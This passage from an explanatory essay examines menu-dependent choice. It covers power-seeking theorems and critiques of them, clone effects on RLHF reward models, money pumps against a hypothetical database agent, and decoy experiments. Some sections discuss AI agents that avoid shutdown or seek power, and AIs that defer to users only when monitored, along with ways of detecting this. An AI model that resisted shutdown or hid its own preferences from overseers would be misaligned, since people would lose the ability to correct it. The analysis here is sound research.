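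Averaged over the six goals, all four agents have the same two-thirds chance of getting fruit. Their choices depend only on the outcomes' values, not their names, so shuffling the values gives each outcome a one-third chance overall. Optimizing less hard therefore doesn't change the average. Turner and Tadepalli prove their result for every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, including one that always picks the worst option.

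The argument doesn't apply to an agent that always goes left whatever its goal, and it can fail for a quantilizer whose base distribution isn't uniform. For example, suppose we replace the ghost with shutting down on request, and the fruit with two ways of carrying on. If the base distribution gives shutting down a probability of 98% and each way of carrying on 1%, a quantilizer with q = 1/2 carries on at most 4% of the time, whatever its goal. However, an operator who wants some work done may keep redrawing until the agent carries on. The agent's safety then depends on how the base distribution divides its probability among the ways of carrying on.

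The theorem requires the larger set to contain relabelled copies of the smaller one, not just more options. For example, going right might lead to a choice between two gambles, one with a 70% chance of the cherry and a 30% chance of the apple, and the other with the odds reversed. The right still has two options and the left has one, but neither gamble is a relabelled version of getting the ghost for certain. If the ghost, cherry and apple are worth 10, 8 and 0 in some order, a maximizer now prefers the ghost under four of the six possible goals. When the ghost is worth 8, for example, the better gamble is worth only 7.

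Turner and Tadepalli also consider *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most ways of assigning rewards to the final screen favour leaving the room. But a learning algorithm is retargetable here only if it can find the way out. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never does, so changing its reward can't make it leave. Go-Explore is much better at exploring and is probably retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that advanced training would therefore tend to produce agents that keep their options open and gain power over people.

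### Whether shuffled goals resemble real ones

The theorem counts goals but doesn't give their probabilities. It assumes that shuffling any goal in the set of possible goals produces another goal in the set, or at least that this holds for the swaps used in the argument. To turn the count into a probability, we also have to assume that training is about as likely to produce one shuffled version of a goal as another.

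In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects that assumption. He calls the problem *designer neutrality*, because the theorems include almost nothing about the people who build the agent. Designers choose goals with some care, so the number of undesirable permutations of a desirable goal doesn't show how often designers will end up with one of them.

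*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the point with the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. He values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of value permutations that favour a crime, but hardly changes the chance that he commits one.

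Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave once it enters. If most goals favour options with enough states, most agents should choose Dreamland, and designers would have an easy way to make them harmless. A defender of the theorem could reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them alike. But then the number of states would no longer predict what the agent will do, and that number was the reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

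In the Dreamland example, a maximizer that values all the harmless states equally gains nothing from having more of them. But a softmax agent or a random satisficer would be more likely to choose a harmless state when there are more of them, for the same reason that it was likely to choose one of the nine unsafe actions. Designers could use this by giving such an agent many versions of a safe action, though an agent able to invent its own plans might produce unsafe versions faster than designers add safe ones.

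Thorstad mainly criticizes an earlier theorem by Turner and others about agents that choose optimally, but he expects many of his objections to apply to its successors. Turner and Tadepalli had already answered some of them in their 2022 paper. They state that their results don't prove that anyone will build a misaligned AI that seeks power, and that the results aren't worrying if the AI shares human interests. They also argue that retargetability matters even if goals aren't random, because a useful training method must be able to produce agents for many different tasks and so must be able to target many different outcomes.

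That is a good reason to expect training methods to be retargetable, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's main objection. A method that can be used to train for many goals may still produce the intended one most of the time. The count of permutations is most informative when designers have little idea which goal their training will produce, and any evidence they have about the goal should carry more weight than the count.

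### How duplicate answers distort a learned reward

Clones also affect how developers teach AI systems what people want. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators compare answers to a question and pick their favourite. Developers fit a *reward model*, which scores each answer, so that softmax applied to the scores predicts these picks. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. This method assumes that annotators follow Luce's rule.

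Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that people's choices between texts can't satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because almost any text has near-equivalents. Their version of the bus problem has the options "dog", "cat" and "feline". Adding "feline" to the menu shouldn't make anyone less likely to pick "dog".

They then show how the mistake can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite kind they get. If annotators see two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, each popular answer gets 30% of the picks and the other gets 40%. The reward model has to match those shares, so it scores the less popular kind higher, by ln(4/3). With one answer of each kind, it would correctly score the popular kind higher, by ln(3/2).

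A language model that already tends to give popular answers makes this worse, because it generates the answers that annotators compare. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training fails if the share of people who prefer the popular kind of answer is smaller than that kind's average share of the answers in sets that contain both kinds. In their simulations, the model starts out giving the popular kind 80% of the time, so with four answers per question, that kind makes up about 66% of the answers in mixed sets. Only 60% of people prefer it, so training teaches the model to give the other kind almost every time.

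The same reversal occurred when Xu and colleagues trained a reward model based on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give short answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, with instructions to prefer an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one 30% of the time. When each of 800 training questions came with one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each came with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, accuracy fell below 50%, and the reward model usually scored the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

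The simulated annotators still picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, but those picks were now split among three answers. Each got about 23%, so the short answer had the largest share, at 30%. The experiment shows that the error still occurs in a real neural network, but it used a single question and simulated annotators, so it can't show how often this happens in practice.

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert each choice from a longer list into several pairwise choices, but warn that this may have its own flaws. They don't propose a new algorithm. The obvious conversion, which counts the picked answer as beating each of the others, doesn't solve the problem. In every hundred questions, the 30 picks of the short answer would produce 90 wins over informative answers. The 70 picks of an informative answer would produce only 70 wins over the short one, because their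 other wins would be over other informative answers, so the short answer would still come out ahead. Asking annotators to rank all four answers would work better. Those who prefer informative answers would then put all three above the short one, giving informative answers 210 wins to the short answer's 90.

Some training methods have the opposite bias, towards the kind of answer with more versions. *Inclusive learning* is meant to produce each kind of answer as often as people prefer it, and uses the logarithm of an answer's probability as its reward. With the same 60–40 split, and annotators comparing one answer of each kind, the model learns to make each popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. If there are 10 popular answers and 100 unpopular ones, their combined weights are 15 and 100, so the model gives a popular answer only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect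 this bias to favour long answers, because there are more ways to word an idea that takes a thousand words than one that takes ten.

### Making reward learning robust to clones

Showing annotators only two answers at a time avoids the reversal in the Oppenheimer experiment, but duplicates can still change a reward that developers learn from these pairs. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a reward model with unlimited data, if it can give every answer its own score, ranks the answers by their average win rate against all the candidates, which is essentially the Borda count. Adding duplicates to the candidates changes that average.

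Suppose three answers to the prompt "Describe Paris" focus on romance, art and food. Annotators prefer romance to food 80% of the time, art to romance 60% of the time, and art to food 55% of the time. Counting an answer's comparison with itself, or with an exact copy, as half a win, the average win rates are:

| | Romance | Art | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer of each kind | 56.7% | 55.0% | 38.3% |
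| A second art answer added | 52.5% | 53.8% | 40.0% |

Romance leads at first because it beats food by a wide margin. Adding a second art answer gives more weight to the comparison between art and romance, which art wins, so art takes the lead even though no annotator has changed their mind. This can happen because no single set of scores fits all three preferences. If one did, the reward model would recover it with or without the duplicate.

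Procaccia and colleagues call a learning method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an answer similar enough to an existing one barely changes any score, and the two similar answers get nearly the same score. They prove that the standard method isn't robust, and propose weighting each answer by how unusual it is. They represent answers as points in a space where similar texts are close together. An answer's weight is the share of that space closer to it than to any other answer.

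In one example, answers sit at three corners of a square. The middle one has a weight of 0.25, and the other two have 0.375 each. Adding a near copy beside one of the heavier answers gives the pair weights of 0.025 and 0.395, or 0.42 together. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two answers' weights, so a group of similar answers counts for little more than one.

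Procaccia and colleagues tested both methods on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward on the original data, but gave art the highest after near-duplicates were added. The weighted method's averages stayed roughly the same. The researchers caution that they built this example to show the problem, and that it doesn't measure how common harmful duplicates are in real training data.

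Another approach, *Nash learning from human feedback*, uses no scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that annotators would prefer at least half the time, on average, to any other mixture. Halpern and colleagues note that for a single question with a fixed list of answers, exact copies make no difference to such a mixture, but near copies can, however close they are. For example, if one answer beats all the others, the mixture consists of that answer alone. If a near copy is then added that 50.1% of annotators prefer to the original, all the probability moves to the copy. This is harmless if the two answers mean the same thing, but it makes the probability of any single answer a poor guide to what the system favours.

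*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a training pipeline in which developers can swap one voting rule for another, and lists independence of clones among the properties to consider when choosing a rule.

All the weighted methods need a way to decide which options are alike. Halpern and colleagues point out that weighting spares developers from finding every duplicate, but they still have to specify when two answers count as close. For an agent that takes actions, similar wording is a poor test. A measure based on wording might treat commands to delete records older than 10 years and older than 10 days as clones, because they differ by one word. It might also treat two commands that wipe the same database as different, because they share no words.

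## Whether menu dependence is a fault, and what it reveals about a chooser

### Trading in circles

A *money pump* is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one, ending up where it started but with less money. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that a pattern of choice is irrational. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) opens with a dean who holds three job contracts, A, B and C, and a professor who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The professor starts with A, pays $20 for each of three swaps, and ends up with A again, $60 poorer.

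The database agent has no such preference cycle. Offered any two actions, it takes the one with the higher score, because only that one reaches the average of the two. A seller who offers one swap at a time therefore can't money-pump it and has to use a menu of three.

Suppose a contractor does database work in exchange for server time, so each swap lowers every score by 1. The agent has already ordered the index, which is worth 70.

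1. The contractor offers to change the order to a rebuild. The menu is the index at 70 and the rebuild at 89. The average is 79.5, and the agent switches.
2. The contractor offers to change it back, and offers a purge as well. The menu is the rebuild at 89, the index at 68 and the purge at 18. The average is 58.3, so the rebuild and the index both pass, and the agent takes the index because it changes less.

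The agent now has the order it began with, but that order is worth only 68. Given a choice between just the two, it would take an index worth 70 over one worth 68, so it is worse off by its own standards. The fees lower all the scores together, so the contractor can repeat the two offers, and after 35 rounds the index is worth nothing.

This pump depends on several assumptions. The agent judges each offer as if it were the last, which Gustafsson calls *myopic choice*, and ignores what it used to have. Its current order counts as an option on the menu, and the fee is too small to change what it picks. The contractor can offer the purge and then withdraw it without the agent learning anything about the actions.

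Losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality, so Gustafsson finds a money pump convincing only if the agent knows all the coming offers in advance. But such an agent can reason backwards. It sees that it would accept the second offer and return to the index at 68, so it declines the first offer, because accepting would mean choosing 68 over 70.

Foresight doesn't always help, though. For circular preferences, Gustafsson builds a pump that collects the payment at the start, and a similar one works on the database agent. On Monday the contractor offers to make the index order final for a fee of 1, or to change it to a purge for free. If the order is still open on Tuesday, he will offer only a free change to the rebuild. The agent knows that on Tuesday it would compare the index at 70 with the rebuild at 90 and choose the rebuild. So its options on Monday are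 a final index at 69, a purge at 20 and, if it waits, a rebuild at 90. The average is 59.7, so the index and the rebuild both pass. The index changes less, so the agent pays the fee. It could have kept the index at 70 by turning down both offers.

The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan on Monday and sticking to it, even if it would choose differently from Tuesday's menu alone. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he holds that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach. But *On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behaviour can violate all the standard consistency conditions and still be invulnerable to money pumps. So whether a menu-dependent agent loses money depends on how it plans as well as on its choice rule.

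Gustafsson thinks an agent's chance of meeting such a contractor is irrelevant, since the agent's rationality shouldn't depend on luck. A designer has more reason to care about that chance, and should probably worry more about a simpler kind of manipulation.

### Steering with options the agent won't take

Anyone who can add options to the database agent's menu can steer its choices without trading with it. Suppose the agent can also restart the server, and that restarting scores 40 and changes even less than adding the index does.

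| Added to the menu | Average | Actions that pass | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55 | Rebuild, index | Index |
| Two useless actions scoring 0 | 36.7 | Rebuild, index, restart | Restart |
| Replacing every server, scoring 150 | 74 | Replacement, rebuild | Rebuild |

The useless actions lower the average enough for the restart to pass. The extreme action raises it enough for the index to fail, which leaves the rebuild as the mildest action that passes. The agent never takes any of the added options, and planning ahead doesn't protect it because it makes only one choice. Nobody can steer an argmax agent with fixed scores in this way.

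In elections this tactic is called *strategic nomination*. A party puts up a candidate who can't win in order to change which of the others wins. In the five-voter Borda election, B beat A only because C was running, so B's supporters had a reason to persuade C to stand. Where voters name a single favourite, a minority party might instead encourage a second candidate from the majority's side to stand, to split the majority's vote. Shops use decoys to influence customers' choices in a similar way.

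Menu dependence matters more when outsiders can add options. They have little influence over an agent that draws up its own list of actions, but they can add to the menu of an agent that chooses among search results or proposals from other programs.

### Learning from the menu

Some menu-dependent choices look sensible. In 1957 Luce and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa described a restaurant customer whose order depends on a dish he doesn't want. In the version in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002), he orders chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also lists frog's legs, because he takes the frog's legs as a sign of a good kitchen.

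His switch is reasonable because he maximizes expected value both times. Suppose steak is worth 10 to him from a good cook and 0 from a bad one, while chicken is worth 6 from either. If he thinks there is a 50% chance that the cook is good, steak is worth 5 on average and he should order chicken. If the frog's legs raise that chance to 80%, steak is worth 8 on average and he should order it.

Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, recount a similar example from Sen. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would rather stay home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Sen says such a menu has *epistemic value*, meaning the chooser learns something from it.

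An added option can reveal the answer to a calculation. The online post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a choice between two bets. One pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2, and the other pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The £10 bet is better for someone who can't factor the number, since the factor could as easily end in 3, 7 or 9. The post then adds a third bet, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173. The equation is true, and anyone who suspects this should switch to the £30 bet, because the smallest factor, 71, ends in 1.

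A commenter replies that the bettor still has a single ranking of the bets at any fixed state of knowledge. Others suggest a test based on this, in which the chooser sees all the options before being offered the menus with and without the extra one. A bettor who has already seen the equation will take the £30 bet either way. The database agent would still switch between the index and the rebuild, because its switching never depended on learning anything. The test could be useful for AI systems whose scores nobody can read directly.

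### The last apple

The test wouldn't change the behaviour of another of Sen's choosers, a dinner guest who politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. She breaks contraction consistency, because she picks an apple from the larger menu and refuses the same apple when the other one is gone. She refuses it because she thinks it rude to take the last one, not because she has learned anything about the apples.

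If a guest won't take the last apple, a host who would like her to have some fruit can put out a second one. This steers her choice but does her no harm, so being steerable doesn't prove that a chooser is at fault. An AI agent instructed to leave at least one server free for other users would likewise take a server only if another remained free, and its designer would want it to.

Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, a violation of contraction consistency is a reason to ask what the chooser is trying to do, and the answer determines whether anything has gone wrong.

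### An agent made of parts that bargain

Menu dependence can also come from a compromise. The post *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* describes a person as a negotiation between an introvert and an extrovert. The extrovert prefers a dinner party to a walk with a friend, and the walk to an evening alone at home. The introvert has the opposite ranking.

Suppose they settle on an option by the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, a bargaining rule that makes the two sides' shares equal and as large as possible. A side's share is what it gains as a fraction of the most it could have gained from the menu. If the sides have to settle on a single option, a natural version of the rule picks the one whose smaller share is largest. The post gives only the rankings, but the following values produce the effect if both sides get 0 when they fail to agree. Each pair of shares lists the introvert's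 first.

| | Value to introvert | Value to extrovert | Shares without home | Shares with home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 6 | 10 | 75%, 100% | 60%, 100% |
| Walk | 8 | 7 | 100%, 70% | 80%, 70% |
| Home | 10 | 1 | – | 100%, 10% |

Without the option of staying home, the party wins because its smaller share is 75%, compared with 70% for the walk. Adding that option raises the most the introvert could get from 8 to 10. This lowers the party's smaller share to 60%, so the person goes for a walk.

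The original solution also lets the sides agree on a lottery. They would then give the walk a 45% chance when home is not on the menu and an 80% chance when it is, but they would never stay at home.

It seems fair to count the introvert's sacrifice as larger when a quiet evening was possible. But the rule has the same weakness as minimax regret. It measures each option against the best one on the menu, so a friend who wants company on a walk can get it by mentioning the option of staying in.

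A designer can have parts of an agent compromise without this menu dependence. Nash's bargaining solution picks the option with the highest product of the two values. The party scores 60, the walk 56 and staying home 10, so the person goes to the party whether or not staying home is available.

### Putting the menu into the options

One defense of contraction consistency is that these choosers only appear to break it because we have described their options too briefly. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts. The guest ranks taking one of two apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple, and she always picks the highest-ranked act available.

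But the same redescription can excuse any behaviour. If we distinguished "adding the index while a purge is available" from "adding the index while no purge is available", and ranked the rebuild between them, the database agent would count as a maximizer too. Kalai and colleagues note that every choice rule counts as maximizing if each menu may have its own ranking. Gustafsson similarly objects that without limits on redescription, no sequence of choices would count as irrational.

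Bossert and Suzumura leave the options unchanged and add a list of norms, each of which forbids a particular option on a particular menu. The guest's norm forbids taking the apple when it is the only apple. She chooses the best option the norms allow, so a single ranking, which places taking an apple above taking nothing, explains both of her choices. But their framework accepts any list of norms, including one that forbids the index whenever the purge is missing. They say they don't endorse every such list.

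Kalai and colleagues propose counting the rankings needed to explain a rule's choices. Argmax needs one. The diner needs two however many dishes there are, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. No rule for N options needs more than N − 1 rankings, and as N grows almost every possible rule needs that many. An explanation with two rankings is therefore informative when there are many options. With only three options, two rankings can explain any rule, so the count can't distinguish the diner from the database agent.

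Kalai and colleagues admit that counting the rankings needed to explain someone's choices is a crude measure. If someone always takes the second-largest slice of cake, it takes ten rankings to account for her choices among a thousand slices, even though "she doesn't want to look greedy" explains them completely.

Gustafsson limits redescription by asking what it is rational to care about. If rationality requires a chooser to be indifferent between two outcomes, we have to treat them as the same. In an example from the philosopher John Broome, you prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but you prefer mountaineering to staying at home because refusing the mountains would make you a coward. Gustafsson says that you may care about being a coward but not about which trip you turned down. Staying at home can therefore count as a separate outcome when it makes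 you a coward, but not merely because the alternative was Rome.

This limit would plausibly excuse the guest, who can reasonably care about being rude, but not the database agent. But someone has to judge which differences are worth caring about, which requires the outside standard Sen said we would need. The judgement is easier for a designer, who can check whether the dependence was intended. Nobody gave the database agent a reason to treat an index differently when a purge is available. It does so as a side effect of using an average.

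### Separating an AI's preferences from its user's

Menu dependence can also be useful evidence about what is going on inside a chooser. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, models an AI that makes choices for someone and follows that person's preferences only some of the time:

P(x from M) = α × u(x) / (sum of u over M) + (1 − α) × v(x) / (sum of v over M)

The person's weights are u, the AI's own weights are v, and α, which Suleymanov calls *compliance*, is the probability that the AI defers to the person. *Alignment* is the similarity between u and v. Each half of the formula obeys Luce's rule, but the mixture does so only if α is 0 or 1, or if u and v are proportional. Within the model, a violation of Luce's rule shows that the AI's preferences differ from the person's and that the AI acts on its own preferences part of the time.

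In one of Suleymanov's examples, an observer sees these choices:

| | x from all three | y from all three | z from all three | x from x and y | y from x and y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| AI | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 7/15 | 8/15 |

On the full menu, the AI might be indifferent, or it might be following the person half the time and working against them the other half. Deleting z distinguishes the two, because an indifferent AI would choose x and y equally often, and this one slightly favours y.

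This happens because z is mostly the AI's own choice. When the AI picks x or y from the full menu, it is following the person five times in eight. Once z is removed, it follows the person only half the time, so its own preference for y has more influence.

To find α, the observer first measures how far the AI departs from Luce's rule, by multiplying its probabilities across the two menus and subtracting:

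1/3 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15 = 1/45

This number is zero when the odds of x against y are the same in both menus. The observer then repeats the calculation with the AI's probabilities from one menu and the person's from the other, does it again with the two swapped, and adds the results:

(1/3 × 2/5 − 1/3 × 3/5) + (1/2 × 8/15 − 1/3 × 7/15) = 2/45

Suleymanov proves that α is the first number divided by the second, which gives 1/2. Subtracting the person's half from the AI's choices leaves the AI's own probabilities for x, y and z, which are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Their order is the reverse of the person's.

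If the AI's choices match the person's perfectly, the method can't distinguish shared preferences from mere deference. The difference matters because a small drop in compliance would do little harm if the AI shares the person's preferences but could do a lot if it doesn't.

Outside the laboratory, an observer may see only the AI's choices. If there are at least four options and the choices violate Luce's rule, the observer can almost always still recover both sets of weights, but cannot tell which set is the AI's and which is the user's. For example, an AI that follows its user three quarters of the time makes the same choices as one that follows its user a quarter of the time, if the two sets of preferences are swapped. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in the field to detect an AI that defers only when monitored.

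The model needs a lot of data. In the example, deleting z lowers x's share of the picks that go to x or y from 50% to 46.7%. An observer who only counts picks would need about 1,800 picks of x or y from each menu for that gap to be twice its standard error.

A chooser can also violate Luce's rule without having a second set of preferences. A softmax agent that rescales its scores to fit the menu does so, as does a quantilizer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) estimated the risk attitudes of twelve language models in a portfolio task, using the scores that the models assign to possible outputs. The models rejected options that were strictly worse than others. But when the prompts varied, their preferences failed tests of invariance and violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, which in models of this kind means Luce's rule. An observer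 could mistake such instability for a hidden agenda.

Suleymanov's model includes a check against this mistake. Every pair of options and menus that violates Luce's rule must give the same α. In the example, comparing y with z also gives 1/2. If an AI violates the rule because of the prompt's wording, we have no reason to expect the same α each time. The model also assumes that the person obeys Luce's rule. Researchers can guarantee this in a laboratory by simulating the person, but the example of the red and blue buses shows why real people may not obey it.

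### When the AI misreads the menu

*Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) considers an AI that has a stable ranking but may misunderstand what is on the menu, overlooking options that are there and including ones that aren't. For example, when asked for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization, it might recommend one from a political science journal because it interprets "economics" too broadly. The model's only restriction is that the AI's reading is *monotonic*, meaning that if it perceives an option in one menu, it also perceives that option in every larger menu that contains the first.

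This restriction lets us infer some of the AI's preferences. Suppose it picks y from a small menu and x from a larger one. It must have seen y in the small menu, so it also saw y in the larger one. Since it picked x anyway, it prefers x to y. Kops and Tsakas prove that a stable ranking and a monotonic reading can explain an AI's picks exactly when these inferences never form a cycle.

The database agent fails this test. It picks the rebuild from a menu of the rebuild and the index, but picks the index once the purge is added. A monotonic misreading could explain this only if the agent preferred the index to the rebuild. But the agent also picks the index when that is the only option and the rebuild when both are available, which would require the opposite preference. So no monotonic misreading can explain its choices, or those of any other AI that always picks something on the menu but breaks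 contraction consistency. If misreadings don't have to be monotonic, they can explain any picks from the menu, so we can't infer anything about the AI's preferences from them, which is the same problem as with unlimited redescription.

To recover the whole ranking, an observer needs a stronger condition, *double monotonicity*, which also requires the AI to be right whenever it takes one menu to be part of another. Kops and Tsakas prove that the only misreadings left are consistent relabellings, in which the AI takes each option for a single option and never takes two for the same one. An observer can discover the labels by offering the options one at a time, then work out the ranking.

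An AI with a recovered ranking can still give bad advice. In one of Kops and Tsakas's examples, the AI prefers x to y and y to z, but reads x as y, y as z and z as x. Offered y and z, it recommends x, which isn't available. Offered x and y, it reads them as y and z and recommends y, although a user with the same ranking would have wanted x. To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas add a condition under which the AI reads every menu correctly.

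The recovered ranking may also differ from the user's, and good recommendations can hide the difference when an observer can recover only part of the ranking. Suppose a traveller prefers the train to the coach and the coach to the plane, and uses an assistant that never notices planes. On every menu with two or more options, the assistant recommends what the traveller would have chosen. It makes a mistake only when the plane is the sole option, and then it recommends a coach that isn't there. An observer can infer from these picks that the assistant prefers the train to the coach, but not where it ranks the plane. If it ranks the plane first, an update that teaches it to read menus correctly will make it recommend the plane whenever one is available.

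## Experiments that add options for people and language models

### How an added option shifts people's choices

Suppose a shop sells a basic television for $300 with a quality score of 60 and a better one for $500 with a score of 80, and half its customers buy each. If the shop adds a $550 model with a score of 75, hardly anyone will buy it, because the $500 television is cheaper and better, but more customers may now choose the $500 television. This is the *attraction effect*, and the $550 model is a *decoy*, an option that people rarely choose but that shifts their choice between the others. If the shop instead adds a $700 model with a score of 100, the $500 television becomes the middle option and its sales rise relative to those of the basic one, which is the *compromise effect*. A $490 model with a score of 79 would take most of its buyers from the $500 television, because the two are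 similar. This is the *similarity effect*, which also appeared in the example of the red and blue buses.

All three effects break Luce's rule. The attraction effect also breaks *regularity*, the much weaker condition that adding an option never raises another option's share. Any chooser that follows Luce's rule satisfies regularity, because a new option adds weight to the denominator and so lowers every other share. A chooser that draws a ranking at random and takes the top option also satisfies it, because on each draw a new option either becomes the top option or leaves the top option unchanged. Neither kind of chooser could produce a rise in the $500 television's share of sales from 50% to 60% when the decoy is added.

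As late as 1977, Luce wrote that no data had violated regularity, according to Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making*. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) then reported a violation in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, finding that a decoy can raise the probability that people choose the option that beats it. Their participants chose among cars, beers, restaurants, lotteries, television sets and film, first from two options and then from three, according to The Decision Lab's *Asymmetrically Dominated Choice*.

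Researchers have since reported the effect in many settings, including in honeybees and slime moulds, but some studies found a weak effect, no effect or a reversed one. Huber and others replied in 2014 that the effect can disappear if people already have a strong preference, don't notice that the decoy is worse, differ in how they weigh the attributes, or have strong feelings about the decoy. In 2021 Trendl and others ran a test with films that avoided all these conditions and found an effect of zero.

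Rath and colleagues add the condition that the decoy must be clearly worse than one option but not the other. Earlier experiments asked people to pick the largest rectangle. If the options are 10 × 5 and 5 × 10 and the decoy is 10 × 4, the decoy is neither wider nor taller than the first option, but it is wider than the second. Anyone who compares areas, however, sees that the decoy is smaller than both options, at 40 against 50. When Rath and colleagues used star shapes that made the difference clear, they found attraction even in a triangular layout, where earlier studies had found reversals. Rectangles in the same layout produced no effect on average. This may explain the reversals, but it doesn't obviously explain the result with films.

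### A pre-registered test of one decision model

Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe, makes choices without writing text. Given a text, a question and a list of options, it returns a probability for each option. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) tested whether those probabilities follow Luce's rule. They pre-registered their hypotheses and analysis, then made 299,463 calls to the model.

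Jev had to sort bank customers' messages into 77 kinds of request, other messages into 150 kinds, and news articles into four topics. For each text, the researchers took the correct label and the wrong label that Jev found most tempting, and asked it to choose between the two. Then they added a third label and measured how far the odds between the first two moved. Suppose a customer writes that a new card hasn't come, the correct label is "card arrival" and the tempting one is "card delivery estimate". The third label could then be:

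- one from another domain, such as "sports";
- a random label from the same set;
- the label most similar to "card arrival";
- the label most similar to "card delivery estimate";
- a paraphrase of "card delivery estimate".

The researchers measured each shift in the natural logarithm of the odds. A shift of 0.3 multiplies or divides the odds by e^0.3, or about 1.35. If Jev assigns 70% to the correct label and 30% to the wrong one, the odds are 2.33 to 1. Multiplying them by 1.35 raises the 70% to about 76%, and dividing them lowers it to about 63%.

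Jev's answers vary a little even when the input is identical, so some of any measured shift is noise. To remove it, Rajput and colleagues ran every list twice. They squared the shift between the short list and the long one, then subtracted half the sum of the squared differences between repeats:

(squared shift) − ((repeat difference, long list)² + (repeat difference, short list)²) / 2

If the noise is independent from call to call, the subtracted term equals, on average, the amount that noise adds to the squared shift. The "typical shift" in the table is the square root of the average result.

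| Added label | Typical shift, banking | Typical shift, 150 kinds of request | Average shift towards the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| From another domain | 0.20 | 0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random, same set | 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.03 |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.31 | 0.26 | +0.01 |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.32 | 0.24 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.52 | 0.43 | +0.36 |

The noise in the same comparisons was between 0.15 and 0.17, so every kind of added label moved the odds by more than chance would. For every kind except the paraphrase, the average shift is much smaller than the typical shift, because the odds moved towards the correct label for some texts and away from it for others. A user therefore couldn't undo the effect with one fixed correction.

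The clearest violation is the label from another domain, which received at most 0.1% of the probability but changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 1.2. Those odds wouldn't change at all if Jev scored each label separately and then scaled the scores to add up to 1, so it must score at least some labels differently depending on what else is on the list. In the same test, Kev-4B, which does score each option separately, moved by only 0.01 to 0.03. A small Qwen model that read all the options in its prompt moved by 0.70 to 1.10.

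These figures come from the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both labels had received at least 5% in a preliminary run. Most choices weren't close enough to change. Across all the banking messages, adding a label other than a paraphrase changed Jev's top choice 5% to 6% of the time, compared with 1% when the researchers repeated the same call.

### When breaking Luce's rule is an advantage

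The paraphrase tests how Jev treats clones. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with the predictions of Luce's rule and of elimination by aspects.

| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's rule predicts | 48.8% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 65.6% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| Jev's answers | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

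In Jev, almost all of the paraphrase's share came from the wrong label, as a designer who worries about duplicates would want. Kev-4B came close to following Luce's rule, and its correct labels lost share as the rule predicts. A model can therefore do badly on a test of Luce's rule partly because it handles clones well. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) proposes a final layer for such models, designed to discount similar options.

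On average, Jev gave the paraphrase about a third of the two wordings' combined share, but it scored the paraphrase above the original in a quarter of the texts. Adding a synonym could therefore change the result for someone who sets a threshold for a single label.

### Longer lists and separate questions

Rajput and colleagues also padded the list with more and more labels, keeping the original two at the top.

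| Options on the list | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical shift, unrelated padding | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
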